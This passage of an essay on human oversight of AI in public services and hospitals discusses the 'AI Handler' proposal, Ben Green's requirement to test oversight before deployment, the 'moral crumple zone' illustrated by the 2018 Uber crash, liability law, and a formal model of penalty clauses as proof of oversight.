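Lt Gen M. U. Nair, a former National Cyber Security Coordinator of India, has proposed a job that includes several of these conditions. In February 2026, in The Week's *Why India needs an AI Handler now*, he argued that every high-impact AI system should have an "AI Handler" inside the organisation that deploys it. The handler would have five attributes:

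- authority to intervene, override, pause or shut down the system when it breaches risk thresholds
- accountability for decisions taken, or not taken, with its outputs
- competence, meaning certified technical, practical and ethical understanding of the system
- visibility to regulators, auditors and courts as the person to contact
- legal and institutional protection when acting in good faith under approved protocols

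Nair's proposal is a much more specific version of Kumar's, which requires only "human interaction". Nair wants national programmes to train handlers and continuously recertify them. He would let small organisations share a handler or hire one as a service, though a shared handler might know little about the hospital using the software.

The handler also differs from a human in the loop. She is responsible for a whole system, so in a busy hospital she couldn't review every triage score. Unless nurses can also reject scores, the system has only a human on the loop.

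Nair's five attributes leave out time and independent information, although he says that people without time can't meaningfully challenge AI outputs. This omission matters because he would hold handlers accountable for decisions within their authority, and organisations liable for deploying uncertified systems or denying handlers authority. A hospital could give one handler full authority over 40 certified systems without breaking either rule, and she would be accountable for what she missed. A duty to provide enough staff and time would close that gap.

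### Proving that oversight works first

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposes that an agency make a written case for a system before anyone appoints an overseer. After reading it, the public or an elected body could reject the system.

The agency would have to show that the use does not cross a "red line", which in Green's view police face recognition does. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Checking a claimant's date of birth against the pension age needs almost no discretion, so a well-tested program could do most of it. Where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it.

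Green would require an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together to show by experiment that the arrangement improves decisions. The agency would test the system first on members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would use it. After deployment, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green would assume that the oversight doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise.

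Green's example of the public stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council publishes the departments' reports and discusses them at an open meeting. An Indian city or state legislature could do something similar for police cameras.

Nair would give a dangerous system a capable handler, while Green also asks whether the agency should have the system at all. That question comes first, since even a perfectly matched handler wouldn't justify a watch list of peaceful protesters. But Green's process has weaknesses. A short experiment can't show whether staff will still be attentive after three years, and a majority may approve surveillance of a minority. The process also covers only government, so it wouldn't apply to private hospitals. An agency could combine the two proposals by using Green's tests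 to decide whether to deploy a system and making Nair's handler responsible for it afterwards.

### The moral crumple zone

Both proposals try to settle who will answer for a failure before one happens. Otherwise the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest, such as a human operator who had little control over the system. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

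On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. When it identified the danger, it delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's own emergency braking during automated driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

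In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's idea. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had some control over the outcome. But they also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly and failing to deal with operators' complacency, and Arizona for its weak supervision of such tests. Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people predictably do badly, with no safe default if she failed. She deserved some of the blame, but the criminal courts punished no one else.

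Green sees the same pattern in Detroit after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that face recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The investigators had done a poor job, but they had not chosen the software.

### Who pays

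Blaming the operator also does little for the victim, who usually needs compensation from an organisation that can afford it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

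The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states were due to put into national law by 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers software and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. This could help a patient injured by a faulty triage tool but not someone who lost her benefits, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial loss. It also does not make the hospital liable for understaffing its oversight.

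The Indian officials who told NDTV about a planned liability framework have not said how it would divide liability between providers, deployers and overseers. India's securities regulator already requires investment advisers to tell clients how far they use AI, and keeps the adviser responsible for the decision. This rule is fair to an adviser who chooses her own tools, but a similar rule would be much less fair to a nurse who has to use the hospital's. The lawyer N. S. Nappinai wants specific criminal provisions and rules that extend to any person using AI. Such a law may create more moral crumple zones unless it accounts for what the person could control.

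### A penalty clause as proof of oversight

In a formal model of September 2026, Bauer examines whether contracts could make oversight credible. A hospital can't see whether the company that supplies its triage service has people who would catch a failure. The company could promise a large payment if the service fails, a promise that would be too risky for a company without such people. The payment must exceed the hospital's loss, because the hospital won't always be able to prove the failure. If *p* is the chance of proof, the payment must be at least 1/*p* times the loss to compensate the hospital on average. For example, a hospital that can prove half of all failures must be promised at least twice its loss.

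Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large. English courts enforce such a payment unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and according to Bauer, an Indian ruling of December 2025 adopted the same test. His main assumption is that courts would recognise keeping capable human overseers as a legitimate interest only where the promised payment could distinguish good providers from bad ones. He acknowledges that no decided case supports this.

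If the assumption holds, expectations about the courts can become self-fulfilling. Let *m* be the multiple of the actual loss that companies expect courts to enforce. The model's next value of *m* is 1 + λ*F*(*m*), where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would be convincing and λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation. With Bauer's figures for England and India, λ is 3. If companies expect a multiple above about 1.77, expectations rise to 4. If they expect less, expectations fall to 1, where the promise is never convincing. Expectations can also collapse if insurers stop covering AI failures for long enough, and may stay low after coverage resumes.

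The figure of 1.77 comes from a model, not a measurement, and ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2 under Bauer's other assumptions. The payment would also go to the hospital, not to the injured patient. But the model gives good reason to keep detailed logs, since even a huge penalty won't encourage careful oversight if nobody can prove a failure.

### Reasons that do not depend on fewer errors

People might want an official involved in an agency's decisions even if the agency's software makes fewer mistakes without an official checking it. They may think it undignified for a claimant to lose her income without a person considering her situation. They may also want someone to explain the decision, hear an appeal or answer for the result.

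Human oversight works badly when the official has no power over the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Indian ration shops that rely on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When the system led to people being denied food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible. A shopkeeper may be present, but if he can't hand over the grain, the customer can't challenge the refusal through him. Similarly, an official who can only press "approve" can't give her own reasons for a decision, because she didn't make it.

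In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how it feels to oversee a system without a real choice. They had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone and choose how to handle ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, though they could also reject them all. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

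The participants were volunteers in a simulation, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. The result still suggests that a designer can remove dangerous options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as the overseer still has a real choice. The trade-off is that people with only one action also made the best decisions, because the AI system had kept the correct action available in the first nine emergencies and they could not choose a wrong one.

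A clerk with no power over a decision can still tell a claimant how to complain. If the law protects her, she can also report the same wrong refusal when she sees it every day. She can do both without the agency presenting her as the person who made the decision. Presenting her that way may even hurt claimants, who might not appeal because they believe that someone has already considered their case.

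Appeal and explanation also don't require a human check on every decision. An agency could have a few capable officials hear appeals. They would need the power to reverse decisions, and the agency would have to tell claimants how to reach them and keep paying claimants until the officials ruled.
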